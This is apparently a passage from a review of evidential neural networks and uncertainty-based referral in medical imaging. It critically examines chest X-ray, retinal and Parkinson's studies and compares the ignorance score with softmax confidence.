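In the benchmark, the credal wrapper used the same ten trained networks as the plain ensemble, but its AUROC was 0.017 higher on near inputs and 0.008 higher on far ones. This improvement can only come from how it summarizes their predictions, so it is some of the clearest evidence that representing ignorance explicitly can help. However, the gain is small and depends on the networks. A credal method that builds its set around a single trained network had an AUROC of only 0.644 on near inputs and 0.678 on far ones, well below that of the ordinary network's confidence.

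Credal sets do not reliably contain the true class probabilities either. Hofman and colleagues tested this on image collections in which many people had labelled each picture, using the proportions of their answers as estimates of the true probabilities. The credal wrapper's set contained those proportions for only 3% of microscope pictures of mouse bone and 23% of MRI scans. Another credal method's sets contained them for 83% of the scans, but were much wider. The test is strict, because the bone pictures had only about 15 annotations each, and proportions based on so few answers can be far from the true probabilities.

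## Chest radiographs: rejecting the cases the network is unsure of

Soon after the evidential network appeared, researchers at Siemens Healthineers, a medical imaging company, and Massachusetts General Hospital tried it on chest X-rays. *Quantifying and Leveraging Classification Uncertainty for Chest Radiograph Assessment* (Ghesu, Georgescu and colleagues, 2019) used the ignorance mass u to decide which X-rays to leave to a radiologist. *Quantifying and Leveraging Predictive Uncertainty for Medical Image Assessment* (Ghesu, Georgescu and colleagues, 2020) extended the work to ultrasound and brain scans.

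They were mainly concerned that experts disagree. They cite a 2018 comparison by Rajpurkar and colleagues in which nine radiologists detected, on average, only half of the abnormalities. Labels based on such readings are bound to contain errors.

The method turns each abnormality into a yes-or-no question. For pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung, the network outputs evidence e⁺ that it is present and e⁻ that it is absent. With two classes, the 2018 formulas become

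E = e⁺ + e⁻ + 2, u = 2/E, p = (e⁺ + 1)/E

where p is the probability of an effusion. The system rejects a film, which means referring it to a radiologist, when u exceeds a threshold.

### The data and the AUROC results

The films came from two public collections, and radiologists re-read a random sample of each for testing.

| | ChestX-Ray8 | PLCO |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 112,120 | 185,421 |
| Patients | 30,805 | 56,071 |
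| Findings labelled | 14 | 12 |
| Source of the original labels | Software that scanned radiologists' reports | A cancer screening trial |
| Test images | 689 | 565 |
| Final test labels | Consensus of four radiologists | Majority of two radiologists and the original label |

The baseline was an ordinary classifier by Guendel and colleagues, with average AUROCs of 0.81 on the standard ChestX-Ray8 test set and 0.88 on the PLCO test set. AUROC is the chance that a film with the abnormality gets a higher p than a film without it. The next table gives the results on the re-read PLCO films.

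| Network and share of films rejected | Granuloma | Fibrosis | Scarring | Lesion | Cardiac abnormality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, none | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Evidential, none | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Evidential, 10% | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Evidential, 25% | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Evidential, 50% | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

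Both abstracts report a gain of 8%, to 0.91, at an expected rejection rate under 25%. The averages in the table show a slightly smaller gain of about 7% over the baseline and 6% over the same network without rejection. Nearly all of the gain comes from rejection, since the evidential network beats the baseline by only 0.01 when both classify every film. Averaging five evidential networks made no significant difference.

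### One film

One of the published ChestX-Ray8 images shows an unusual-looking effusion that the original label missed. The network gave it p = 0.45 and u = 0.90, so E was about 2.2, with no evidence for an effusion and 0.2 units against. A cut-off of 0.5 on p would have wrongly classified the image as "no effusion", but it was rejected as too uncertain.

A film with 44 units of evidence for an effusion and 54 against would also have p = 0.45, but its u would be only 0.02. So u distinguishes doubt due to too little evidence from doubt due to conflicting evidence, which p alone cannot do. It is less clear that u helps in choosing films to refer. A rule that refers every film with p near 0.5 would have caught both the unusual effusion and the film with conflicting evidence, whereas a threshold on u would accept the film with conflicting evidence despite its large chance of error.

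The formulas also keep u low whenever p is close to 0 or 1. Neither p nor 1 − p can fall below 1/E, which is u/2, so u is never more than twice the smaller of the two. If the network gives an unfamiliar film a p of 0.02, u is at most 0.04, and the system will almost certainly accept the film even if the prediction is wrong.

### What the radiologists' second reading showed

Ghesu and colleagues tested whether u is related to wrong labels for pleural effusion in the 689 re-read ChestX-Ray8 films. The average u was 0.41 on the films whose label the four radiologists changed and 0.16 on the rest. AUROC was 0.976 on the films with unchanged labels, compared with 0.89 on the whole set, so the films with corrected labels seem to account for most of the network's mistakes.

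The radiologists said that the corrected films included easy ones, which the software had probably mislabelled, as well as subtle or atypical effusions. The network computes u from the image alone, so u cannot reveal a wrong label on an easy film. The higher average probably comes from the difficult films. Ghesu and colleagues call u "indicative of reader errors", which is a slight overstatement, because some of the errors were the software's and the study did not measure the mistakes of individual readers.

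The exact values of u mean little because, as Shen and colleagues showed, they depend largely on the weight of the training penalty. The 2019 paper describes lowering that weight from 1 during training, and the 2020 paper describes raising it from 0.1, yet both report the same results.

Ghesu and colleagues also used u to clean the training data. Removing the 15% of training films with the highest u and retraining the network raised the AUROC for effusion from 0.89 to 0.93. This result is better than the gains from rejection in one respect, because the retrained network classified all 689 test films. They did not try removing the same number of films based on another score, such as the network's ordinary confidence.

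Both papers state that u is higher for out-of-distribution inputs, but neither tests this. The test films came from the same collections as the training films, and the network had trained on every abnormality it was tested for. Some test films may have come from patients whose other films were in the training set, since the 2020 paper mentions a split by patient only for the training and validation films. In the ultrasound test, the network classified images as showing the left or the right kidney, and rejecting 20% of the images raised the AUROC from 0.972 to 0.991. The difficulty there was also ambiguity between familiar classes. The results therefore apply to ambiguous and mislabelled images, which are common in clinics, but don't show whether u would be higher for a disease the network had not trained on.

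### Why rejection raises accuracy

Suppose a network misclassifies 100 of 1,000 films and a clinic refers 250 of them. If the clinic chooses them at random, about 75 errors remain among the other 750, and the error rate is still 10%. If it uses a score that places 60 of the errors among the 250, only 40 remain and the error rate falls to 5.3%. Accuracy on the remaining films rises whenever the referred films have a higher error rate than the whole set. The improvement therefore shows that the score finds errors better than chance, but not whether it measures ignorance.

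As with temperature scaling on two classes, only the ranking of predictions by confidence matters. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) simulated two models that ranked the same predictions in the same order. The models' calibration errors were 0.02 and 0.45, but both separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.82.

Rejection can raise the AUROC for a disease in the same way. Suppose three diseased films have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three healthy ones have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The diseased film has the higher probability in eight of the nine pairs of one diseased and one healthy film, so the AUROC is 0.89. Rejecting the two films closest to 0.5 raises it to 1 without using any ignorance mass, but removes one of the three diseased patients.

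Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022), in *AUC-based Selective Classification*, proved that for any two-class classifier, rejecting the cases in a certain band of scores raises the AUROC on the rest. The band need not be centred on 0.5. Its upper end is a quantile of all the scores, found by multiplying the AUROC by the share of healthy cases. With an AUROC of 0.86 and disease in 10% of films, the band ends at the 77th percentile. For such a rare finding, the score at that percentile will often be well below a probability of 0.5.

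### Comparisons with ordinary confidence

Ghesu and colleagues made one comparison at equal rejection rates, for pleural effusion on ChestX-Ray8. For their own network they rejected the films with the highest u, and for the baseline they rejected those with predicted probabilities closest to 0.5. They concluded that probability alone is not an effective basis for rejection.

This comparison is weak evidence for u. The two scores came from different networks, so a difference in results could come from the networks rather than the scores. The band around 0.5 may also have been a poor choice for the baseline. In the PLCO tests, the baseline's decision threshold was the one that gave the best average F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For an uncommon finding, this threshold can be far below 0.5. If it were 0.2, the baseline would classify a film with a probability of 0.25 as positive,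 and a narrow band around 0.5 would not reject it. A fairer test would have rejected the same number of films using the evidential network's own p, but neither paper reports one.

There is also a theoretical reason to want that test. Pugnana and Ruggieri explain that if the probabilities are correct, the best rule for avoiding errors is to reject the cases where the predicted class has the lowest probability. An ignorance score can therefore do better only where the probabilities are wrong. Unfamiliar films are an obvious place to look for such an advantage, but Ghesu and colleagues did not test any.

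Rejecting chest X-rays based on an ordinary network's probabilities has had mixed results. In *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025) rejected films with high entropy, which peaks at a probability of 0.5. They tested four findings in each of three collections, and AUROC rose in eight of the twelve cases and fell in four. In one collection, rejecting 25% of the films raised AUROC for an enlarged heart from 0.687 to 0.709, but rejecting 43% lowered AUROC for consolidation from 0.733 to 0.680.

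Ghesu and colleagues' average gain of 0.05 at 25% rejection is larger than any of these, so u may have ranked the films better than entropy would have. But the films, findings and networks were all different, so comparing the two sets of results cannot show whether it did.

Other studies have compared several scores on the same medical images, but none included scores from an evidential network. Bernhardt and colleagues tested nine scores on six image datasets, including 26,684 chest X-rays from a pneumonia challenge. None consistently beat softmax confidence at detecting errors. Ensembles classified images more accurately, but they were not consistently better at detecting errors once the measure accounted for their higher accuracy.

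In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) also tested rejection when the images change. They combined three chest X-ray collections, corrupted some films with noise, blur and other distortions, and in separate tests held out a whole collection to imitate a new hospital. The table gives the percentage error rate on accepted films, averaged over all rejection rates. The last two methods train a network to output a separate uncertainty or confidence score, so they are the most similar to u in the comparison.

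| Score | Familiar films | Corrupted films | Films from another source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, average softmax | 14.9 | 17.9 | 22.1 |
| Learned confidence (DeVries and Taylor) | 14.7 | 18.4 | 23.5 |
| Learned abstention score (Deep Gamblers) | 19.4 | 26.5 | 32.8 |

Learned confidence was slightly better than softmax on familiar films and slightly worse on films from another source, where it should have helped most. The abstention score was much worse throughout. An evidential network might have done better, but these results are good reason not to assume that a separate uncertainty output works better than softmax confidence.

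### Where the diseased patients go

Neither of Ghesu and colleagues' papers reports how many diseased patients' films were rejected. The number may be high. In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) tested 18 rejection methods, none of them evidential, on seven data sets in which the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the cases. When set to reject 30% of cases, 11 of the methods cut the rarer class's average share of the accepted cases by more than half.

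Suppose 100 of 1,000 films show disease and the clinic rejects 300. If this halves the share of diseased films from 10% to 5% among the 700 accepted, 35 diseased films remain there and the other 65 go to a radiologist. This could be a sensible way to divide the work, since the radiologist would see most of the disease. But accuracy on the accepted films would overstate how well the program detects disease, because a program that called all 700 healthy would be right 95% of the time while missing all 35 diseased patients.

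The same problem affects one of Ghesu and colleagues' most impressive figures, an F1 score above 0.99 for films without a granuloma after half of the films were rejected. If only 1% of the accepted films had a granuloma, a program that called every film clear would score 0.995. That strategy would not raise the AUROC, but the AUROC estimate becomes less precise when few diseased films remain.

A network may confidently miss the patients who most need a diagnosis. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied 156,848 chest X-rays labelled for pleural effusion. Doctors often treat an effusion with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the effusion. It then misses patients who have an effusion but no tube, many of whom may be undiagnosed.

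As Jones and colleagues rejected more of the films with low softmax confidence, average accuracy rose, but accuracy on the worst-served group sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results. An evidential network could fail in the same way if it had learned to treat a missing tube as strong evidence against an effusion. It would then assign a low uncertainty, u, to patients with an effusion but no tube, and accept their films.

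## Retinal photographs: diseases the network was never taught

Ghesu and colleagues tested their network only on abnormalities it had trained on. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-inspired open set learning for retinal anomaly identification*, also tested an evidential network on eye diseases missing from its training. Their network, UIOS, classifies photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It flagged more than four in five cases of the unfamiliar diseases as uncertain. But an ordinary softmax network did nearly as well on those diseases, so this result alone doesn't show how much the ignorance score contributed.

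### Training and threshold

UIOS has nine categories. Two are the normal retina and tigroid fundus, a striped appearance caused by thinning pigment. The other seven are pathological myopia, glaucoma, retinal vein occlusion, retinal detachment, age-related macular degeneration, diabetic retinopathy and central serous chorioretinopathy, in which fluid collects under the retina. Wang and colleagues collected 10,034 photographs from five eye clinics and split them at random into 6,016 for training, 2,008 for validation and 2,010 for testing. They do not mention keeping each patient's photographs together, so some patients may appear in both the training and test sets.

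The network is a ResNet-50 that computes belief masses and u with the 2018 formulas but is trained with a different loss. The main part of this loss is one of the logarithmic losses that Sensoy and colleagues had tried and rejected because they produced excessive belief masses. Wang and colleagues add the term −log b, where b is the belief mass of the right class. This term reaches zero only when b is 1 and u is 0, so it keeps rewarding the network for adding evidence on familiar pictures. That may help it detect unfamiliar pictures, since Shen and colleagues' networks did this best when the target u for familiar ones was close to zero.

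To set the referral threshold, Wang and colleagues used only the validation photographs, all of which belonged to the nine categories. They chose the value of u that maximized

2 × (share of wrong answers referred) − (share of right answers referred)

The resulting threshold was 0.1158. With nine classes, UIOS therefore accepts a photograph if the total evidence exceeds about 69. A clinic would have to set its threshold in much the same way, because it cannot collect examples of every disease that might appear in its photographs.

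### Results on the nine categories

Besides the internal test set, Wang and colleagues used two collections with the same nine categories. One has 435 outside photographs from a public data set. The other has 3,716 atypical photographs, which show early, advanced or ambiguous forms of the conditions. For example, the training photographs of diabetic retinopathy show multiple tiny bulges in the blood vessels along with bleeding and fatty deposits, while an atypical photograph may show only the bulges.

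| | Internal test | Outside data | Atypical cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, standard network | 92.20% | 80.69% | 64.74% |
| F1, UIOS | 97.29% | 87.19% | 77.15% |
| F1, UIOS after referral | 99.55% | 97.01% | 91.91% |
| Referral rate | 9.75% | 23.22% | 47.55% |

The F1 scores are averages over the nine categories. The scores after referral cover only the photographs that UIOS accepted, so the 91.91% for atypical cases is based on about half of those cases.

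F1 does not show how many mistakes referral prevented, but the number of mistakes can be calculated from the tables of sensitivity and image counts in the 2023 preprint of *Uncertainty-inspired Open Set Learning for Retinal Anomaly Identification*. The last row of the next table gives the average number of mistakes that would remain if the clinic referred the same number of photographs at random.

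| | Internal test | Outside data | Atypical cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, standard network | 132 | 66 | 1,265 |
| Errors, UIOS | 40 | 40 | 795 |
| Photographs referred | 196 | 101 | 1,767 |
| Referred although correctly classified | 162 | 67 | 1,118 |
| Errors left after referral | 6 | 6 | 146 |
| Errors left after random referral | 36 | 31 | 417 |

On the atypical cases, UIOS with referral made 1,119 fewer errors than the standard network did without it. Of these, 470 were avoided because UIOS classified better even before referring anything. Referring 1,767 photographs at random would have removed another 378 errors, and choosing them by u removed 271 more than that. On the internal test, better classification accounts for 92 of the 126 errors avoided. The score clearly finds errors better than chance, but UIOS had classified most of the referred photographs correctly. Wang and colleagues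 list the extra work this creates for doctors as a limitation of their study.

UIOS also performed below its averages on atypical cases of macular degeneration, recognizing only 146 of 329. It accepted 126 of the 329 without review and misclassified 26 of those, about one in five.

The better classification seems to come from the extra term in the loss rather than from the evidential output itself. When Wang and colleagues trained the network with the evidential loss but without the extra term, its average F1 over the three test sets was 78.27%, slightly below the standard network's 79.21%. With the extra term it rose to 87.21%. They suggest that the evidential formulas reduce the network's confidence in its features and that the extra term restores it, which is plausible. They did not test the version without the extra term on diseases absent from training, so it is unclear whether the term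 also improved detection of those diseases.

### Untrained diseases and unusable pictures

The main test of unfamiliar diseases used 1,380 photographs from the five clinics, showing six conditions the network had not been trained on, including retinitis pigmentosa, macular holes and blocked retinal arteries. UIOS flagged 86.67% of them. It also flagged 82.27% of 502 photographs from the public data set that fell outside the nine categories, and 89.40% of 1,066 photographs whose quality was too poor for clinical use.

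The next table converts these rates into misses, which are pictures that a method accepted as certain. It includes four simpler methods. One uses the entropy of the softmax probabilities. Another, test-time augmentation, runs the network on several altered copies of each picture and measures how much its answers vary.

| Pictures | Number | UIOS | Softmax entropy | Ensemble | Dropout | Test-time augmentation |
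|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained diseases, five clinics | 1,380 | 184 | 240 | 287 | 387 | 603 |
| Untrained categories, public data | 502 | 89 | 84 | 95 | 151 | 209 |
| Unusable photographs | 1,066 | 113 | 164 | 308 | 487 | 473 |
| Scans of retinal blood vessels | 304 | 3 | 304 | 0 | 124 | 295 |
| Everyday photographs | 17,125 | 654 | 9,444 | 2,766 | 4,528 | 8,751 |

All 184 patients' photographs in the first row received a wrong diagnosis that UIOS treated as reliable. How much harm that would do depends on the diagnosis. A patient whose macular hole was mistaken for macular degeneration would probably still see an eye doctor, while one whose photograph was classified as normal might not. Wang and colleagues give only the detection rates, not the labels that the missed cases received.

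The 502 photographs from the public data set do not all test new diseases. The preprint lists 159 as "blur fundus", a fault of the picture. If UIOS flagged those at the same rate as the other poor photographs, it flagged about 79% of the remaining 343. Another 50 show a large optic cup, a main sign of glaucoma, which is one of the trained categories. UIOS may have had good reason to be confident about some of these. Wang and colleagues left out photographs showing isolated signs such as cotton-wool spots or bleeding in front of the retina, to avoid confusion between overlapping abnormalities. Such signs can occur in the trained diseases too, so the excluded photographs might have been among the hardest cases.

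The 435 outside photographs of known conditions came from the same data set, so the two groups can be combined. UIOS accepted 334 photographs of known conditions, six of which it misclassified, and 89 of diseases it was not trained on. It was therefore wrong on 95 of the 423 photographs it accepted, or 22%, even though its F1 on the known conditions was 97.01%.

Conditions the network was never trained on make up more than half of that data set, and an ordinary clinic would see far fewer. If they affected 50 of 1,000 patients and UIOS performed as it did on the public data, it would accept about 729 of the 950 patients with known conditions and get 13 of them wrong. It would also accept nine of the other 50, all of them wrongly. The untrained conditions would then account for about 40% of the confident errors, but only 5% of the patients.

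UIOS had its clearest advantage on images that were not retinal photographs. It flagged 99.81% of more than 6,000 cross-sectional scans of the retina, while softmax entropy flagged 2.72% and the best of the simpler methods flagged 26.10%. The standard network was confident about nearly all of these scans, which is the fault that evidential networks are meant to fix. But a clinic could filter out such scans much more simply by checking which machine produced the file.

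### Comparison at equal referral rates

Softmax entropy came closest to UIOS on untrained diseases, missing 324 of the 1,882 photographs in the first two rows of the table, while UIOS missed 273. But each method had its own threshold, and Wang and colleagues report the referral rate on familiar photographs only for UIOS. If entropy referred fewer familiar photographs than UIOS, a threshold that referred slightly more might have closed the gap, but if it referred more, the advantage of UIOS is larger than it appears.

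The same difficulty affects the F1 scores for the nine categories. Each cell gives the F1 before and after referral, in percent.

| Method | Internal test | Outside data | Atypical cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 93.28; 98.45 | 73.54; 83.11 | 61.97; 74.44 |
| Ensemble | 94.59; 98.66 | 84.98; 93.24 | 64.10; 78.14 |
| Test-time augmentation | 91.61; 96.22 | 77.06; 86.02 | 65.63; 72.40 |
| Softmax entropy | 91.46; 99.05 | 77.63; 81.35 | 65.40; 82.66 |
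| UIOS | 97.29; 99.55 | 87.19; 97.01 | 77.15; 91.91 |

UIOS had the highest score in every column, before and after referral. On the atypical cases, referral by entropy raised F1 by 17 points and referral by u raised it by 15, so UIOS still led there only because it had started with a higher score. On the outside data, entropy raised F1 by 4 points and u by 10. After referral, UIOS's lead over the ensemble was statistically significant on the atypical cases (p = 0.009), but not on the internal test (p = 0.058) or the outside data (p = 0.286).

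The ensemble was also weaker than the usual kind because, to save time, Wang and colleagues built it from checkpoints saved at different points of a single training run. If the networks had been trained separately, their predictions would probably differ more on unfamiliar pictures.

Wang and colleagues describe the entropy method as the standard network with its uncertainty measured by entropy, so the two should have the same F1 before referral. Yet for atypical diabetic retinopathy, the standard network has an F1 of 53.43% and the entropy method 79.47%. The figures probably come from two separate training runs. If so, random variation in training can change the F1 for one disease by more than the average difference between UIOS and the standard network.

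A better test would compare u with the top probability from the UIOS network itself, so that both scores come from the same classifier. With nine classes, the top probability can never exceed 1 − 8u/9, so every photograph with u of at least 0.1158 has a top probability below 0.90. A clinic that referred every photograph with a top probability below 0.90 would therefore catch every photograph that u flags, including all the flagged untrained diseases. It would also refer photographs with plenty of conflicting evidence, some of which UIOS had misclassified. It remains unclear how many extra referrals this would cause, and whether a lower probability threshold could avoid them without missing the untrained diseases. Controlled comparisons on other medical data have found no advantage for the ignorance score over top probability.

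With its ignorance score, UIOS takes 0.34 milliseconds per image, which is faster than the ensemble (1.01) and dropout (18.11) but the same as softmax entropy.

### A foundation model for retinal scans

FMUE, the same group's next system, reads optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. *Enhancing Diagnostic Reliability of Foundation Model with Uncertainty Estimation in OCT Images* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) builds FMUE on RETFound, a foundation model (a large network trained on unlabelled data that can be adapted to many tasks). The team froze RETFound's weights, trained a small number of added weights, and attached an evidential output for 11 retinal conditions.

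Peng and colleagues had 102,224 images from only 784 people, or about 130 per person. They split the images by patient, which prevents the overlap that may have affected UIOS. But the 19,046 internal test images therefore come from roughly 160 people, so they provide much less independent evidence than the same number of images from different people would.

They chose the threshold by removing the most uncertain validation images one at a time until either the accuracy or the share of diseased images among the rest fell below its starting value. The condition on diseased images addresses a problem with the chest X-ray studies, where referral can raise accuracy by removing most of the diseased patients.

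The table compares FMUE with an ordinary version of RETFound and with UIOS retrained on the scans. Where a cell has two numbers, the second is the score after referral.

| | RETFound | UIOS | FMUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, internal test | 95.44% | 94.01%; 96.11% | 96.76%; 98.44% |
| Referral rate, internal test | – | 12.21% | 9.92% |
| Accuracy, five outside data sets | 88.08% | 80.66%; 87.60% | 88.75%; 92.73% |
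| Referral rate, outside data sets | – | 43.55% | 47.86% |
| Untrained diseases missed, same clinic (6,656 images) | – | 1,225 | 1,017 |
| Untrained diseases missed, elsewhere (497 images) | – | 68 | 52 |
| Poor scans missed (793 images) | – | 80 | 70 |

RETFound, which has no evidential output, beat UIOS on both the internal and the outside scans. UIOS uses an older and smaller network, so feature quality seems to have mattered more than the kind of output. FMUE beat RETFound by 1.3 points on the internal test, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.073).

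Peng and colleagues recognize that comparing FMUE and UIOS after referral is unfair because each removes different images. They therefore plot accuracy against the share of images kept. On the outside data, the area under that curve is 97.03% for FMUE and 89.23% for UIOS. This is the right kind of comparison, but FMUE also classifies better before referral. Both methods are also evidential, so the comparison lacks an ordinary network as a baseline, and the RETFound column has dashes where those results would be. Peng and colleagues treat an ordinary network as providing no measure of uncertainty, although its softmax confidence could have served as a referral score.

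A change of scanner appears to raise u almost as readily as a change of disease. All the training images came from two Topcon models, while most of the outside data came from other machines. FMUE referred about half of the outside images, and 72.5% in one data set, although they showed only conditions it had trained on. It classified 40.40% of all the outside images correctly but still referred them, so more than four in five of its referrals there were unnecessary. The 89.55% detection rate for untrained diseases from elsewhere is also less impressive because those scans came from unfamiliar machines too.

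The results on outside data are inconsistent. FMUE's overall accuracy after referral is reported as 92.73%, which cannot be right if its accuracy on the five separate data sets ranges from 94.24% to 99.18%. The separate referral rates also average about 58%, whereas the reported overall rate is 47.86%. At least one of these figures must be wrong, and until that is resolved, it is hard to judge how much referral helps on outside data.

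### Comparison with ophthalmologists

Peng and colleagues also gave 1,000 of the internal test images to two ophthalmologists, one with five years of experience and one with ten. FMUE had an F1 of 95.17%, compared with 61.93% for the junior doctor and 76.72% for the senior one. (The abstract gives 71.72% for the senior doctor.) When FMUE referred 14.4% of the images, its F1 rose to 97.13%. The doctors disagreed on 42.5% of the images, and their F1 was 83.67% on the images where they agreed.

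Each test image was a single slice, whereas ophthalmologists usually examine the whole three-dimensional scan. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this lowered the doctors' accuracy. The images came from the same machines as FMUE's training data, and graders had selected them for showing characteristic features.

The odds of an error were about eight times as high among the images FMUE flagged, but its flags had no significant relation to the images on which the doctors disagreed (p = 0.65). Peng and colleagues attribute the doctors' disagreement to aleatoric uncertainty, but with only two doctors, some of it may instead reflect the gap in their experience. Either way, the result suggests that a doctor could often read the referred images without difficulty, which is what a clinic would want.

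The journal version, *Enhancing AI reliability* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2024), extends FMUE to 16 conditions. FMUE's internal F1 was 95.74%, against 92.03% to 93.66% for competing systems, and referral raised it to 97.44%. In the comparison with doctors, which now includes more experienced readers, FMUE scored 96.30%, retinal experts 86.95%, senior doctors 82.71% and junior doctors 66.55%. FMUE flagged over 85% of images that were of poor quality or showed untrained diseases. It therefore accepted up to 15% of them as certain, about the same as UIOS did on retinal photographs, even though its network is much stronger.

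### Later tests

*Clinician-Friendly Foundation Models for Ophthalmic Image Diagnostics without Fine-Tuning or Technical Barriers* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes GlobeReady, a later system from some of the same researchers. GlobeReady compares a new picture with a library of labelled ones and gives it the label of the closest match. Its training includes an evidential objective, but it does not use u to decide which cases to refer. Its confidence score comes from Monte Carlo dropout, with 100 passes for each library picture.

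That score separated wrong diagnoses from right ones with an AUROC of 0.922 on retinal photographs and 0.806 on OCT scans. Referring the cases below a threshold fixed in advance raised accuracy from 93.9% to 99.4% on the photographs and from 87.2% to 96.2% on the scans. Referral can therefore produce large gains without an ignorance mass. These results do not show that dropout is the better score, because GlobeReady differs from UIOS in almost every other respect.

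The researchers tested GlobeReady on patients from China, Singapore, Vietnam and the United Kingdom. On photographs from a British screening programme, it was 33.6% accurate with the original Chinese library and 90.2% accurate after they added labelled examples from that programme. For a hospital with a new population or camera, a modest set of local examples may help more than any uncertainty score, because referral alone would mean sending most patients to a doctor.

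All these diagnostic tests used images that hospitals had already collected. The only prospective part of the GlobeReady study was a questionnaire in which 31 ophthalmologists rated how easy the program was to use. *Foundation Models in Diagnosis of Ophthalmic Diseases* (2026) reviews 12 foundation models for eye disease, including FMUE. Nearly all of them still lack prospective validation, according to the summary in AlphaGalileo's *Ophthalmic Foundation Models*.

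## Parkinson's disease and blood smears: comparisons with simpler methods

The retinal studies did not show whether referring patients by an ignorance score prevents more errors than referring the same number by a simpler score. Two studies of other diseases come closer to answering this, one using home tests for Parkinson's disease and the other blood smears from people with leukaemia. In both, researchers trained evidential networks and simpler ones on the same data and measured the error rate on the cases each method would keep.

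### Home tests for Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease slows movement, reduces facial expression and changes the voice, and a webcam and microphone can record all three signs at home. In the conference paper *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), Azad, Islam and colleagues compared an evidential classifier with a Bayesian network and a network that used Monte Carlo dropout. They tested each on three tasks: tapping finger and thumb together, alternating a smile with a neutral face, and reading a short passage aloud.

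On all three tasks, the evidential classifier was clearly less accurate than the other two and much worse calibrated. It was also often very confident when it was wrong. Azad and colleagues conclude that it "looked good on paper, but failed in practice". Their public summary contains no figures for accuracy, calibration error or risk. Discarding the 20% of samples with the highest uncertainty noticeably lowered the error rate on the rest, but the summary does not break this result down by method.

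The confident mistakes are a particular problem for the ignorance score, u, because u must be low when confidence is high. With two classes, u is at most twice the smaller probability, so a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.95 has a u of at most 0.1. A clinic that referred only patients with a high u would have accepted these mistakes.

Lower accuracy also makes it hard to judge the score separately from the classifier. Suppose a dropout network makes 120 errors on 1,000 recordings and refers 200 recordings, including 50 of the errors. Its error rate on the rest is 70 in 800, or 8.8%. Suppose an evidential network makes 200 errors and also refers 200 recordings, including 110 of the errors. It refers a larger share of its errors, but its error rate on the rest is 11.3%, so a clinic would still prefer the dropout network.

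Azad and colleagues advise clinicians not to trust raw softmax probabilities. Their results do not support this advice, because none of the three methods they compared was an ordinary softmax network.

### The recordings

Azad and colleagues used publicly shared measurements from earlier work. These were probably released with *Accessible, At-Home Detection of Parkinson's Disease via Multi-Task Video Analysis* (Islam, Adnan and colleagues, 2024), which covers the same three tasks and shares two authors with the later study.

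| Task | Sessions | Participants | Sessions with Parkinson's | Test sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger tapping | 1,374 | 1,167 | 41.3% | 208 |
| Smile | 1,684 | 1,357 | 32.8% | 321 |
| Speech | 1,655 | 1,265 | 33.9% | 310 |

Islam and colleagues kept each participant's sessions together when they divided the data, so no one appears in both the training and test sets. But the test sets are small. With 208 sessions, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so a gap of two or three points on one task could easily be due to chance. A clear gap on all three tasks is more convincing, even though many participants did more than one task.

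Islam and colleagues also built their own network, UFNet, which combines the three tasks. It uses Monte Carlo dropout to make repeated predictions for each session and withholds its answer if their 95% confidence interval includes 0.5. It withheld 2.3% of its answers. Accuracy on the rest was 88.0%, with a sensitivity of 79.3% and a specificity of 92.6%. In a test set of 197 sessions, that leaves about 23 errors, of which about 14 are missed cases of Parkinson's.

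The rule may withhold so few predictions because of how it defines uncertainty. If it uses the usual interval for an average, the interval narrows as the number of predictions grows. When single predictions have a standard deviation of 0.1, the interval extends 0.036 on each side of the average after 30 runs, but only 0.011 after 300. Running the network more times would then reduce referrals without making it more accurate. Dropout may well have beaten the evidential classifier in Azad and colleagues' study, but it still needs a sensible referral rule.

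Azad and colleagues' summary mentions no test on unfamiliar inputs. In a home test, these would include people with other conditions that cause tremor or slow movement, and recordings made in different surroundings. Different surroundings are a particular worry because of how Islam and colleagues recruited participants. Among the 845 people who completed all three tasks, 9% of the home group had Parkinson's, compared with 46% of those referred by clinicians and 68% of those from a Parkinson's wellness centre. If each group recorded in its own surroundings, a speech network could partly learn to recognize the room or the microphone instead of the disease. It might then produce strong evidence for "healthy", and so a low u, when someone with Parkinson's recorded at home.

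### When one class is scarce

In many screening programmes, far fewer than a third of the people have the disease. Xia, Dang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Health Diagnostics via Class-Balanced Evidential Deep Learning* that studies of uncertainty often overlook this imbalance, and that it biases the evidence a network learns for each class.

Shen and colleagues' formula for the training target shows one way that scarce positives can make the ignorance score, u, misleading. Suppose a network cannot distinguish the patients in a group, 5% of whom have the disease. With ν = 100, the Dirichlet parameters in the target are 96 for healthy and 6 for diseased. Each patient then gets a 0.06 probability of disease and a u of 2/102, or 0.02. The network therefore classifies all the diseased patients as healthy, with almost no ignorance. If half of the group had the disease, u would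 still be 0.02, but both probabilities would be 0.5. A rule that refers patients when the top probability is low would then refer everyone.

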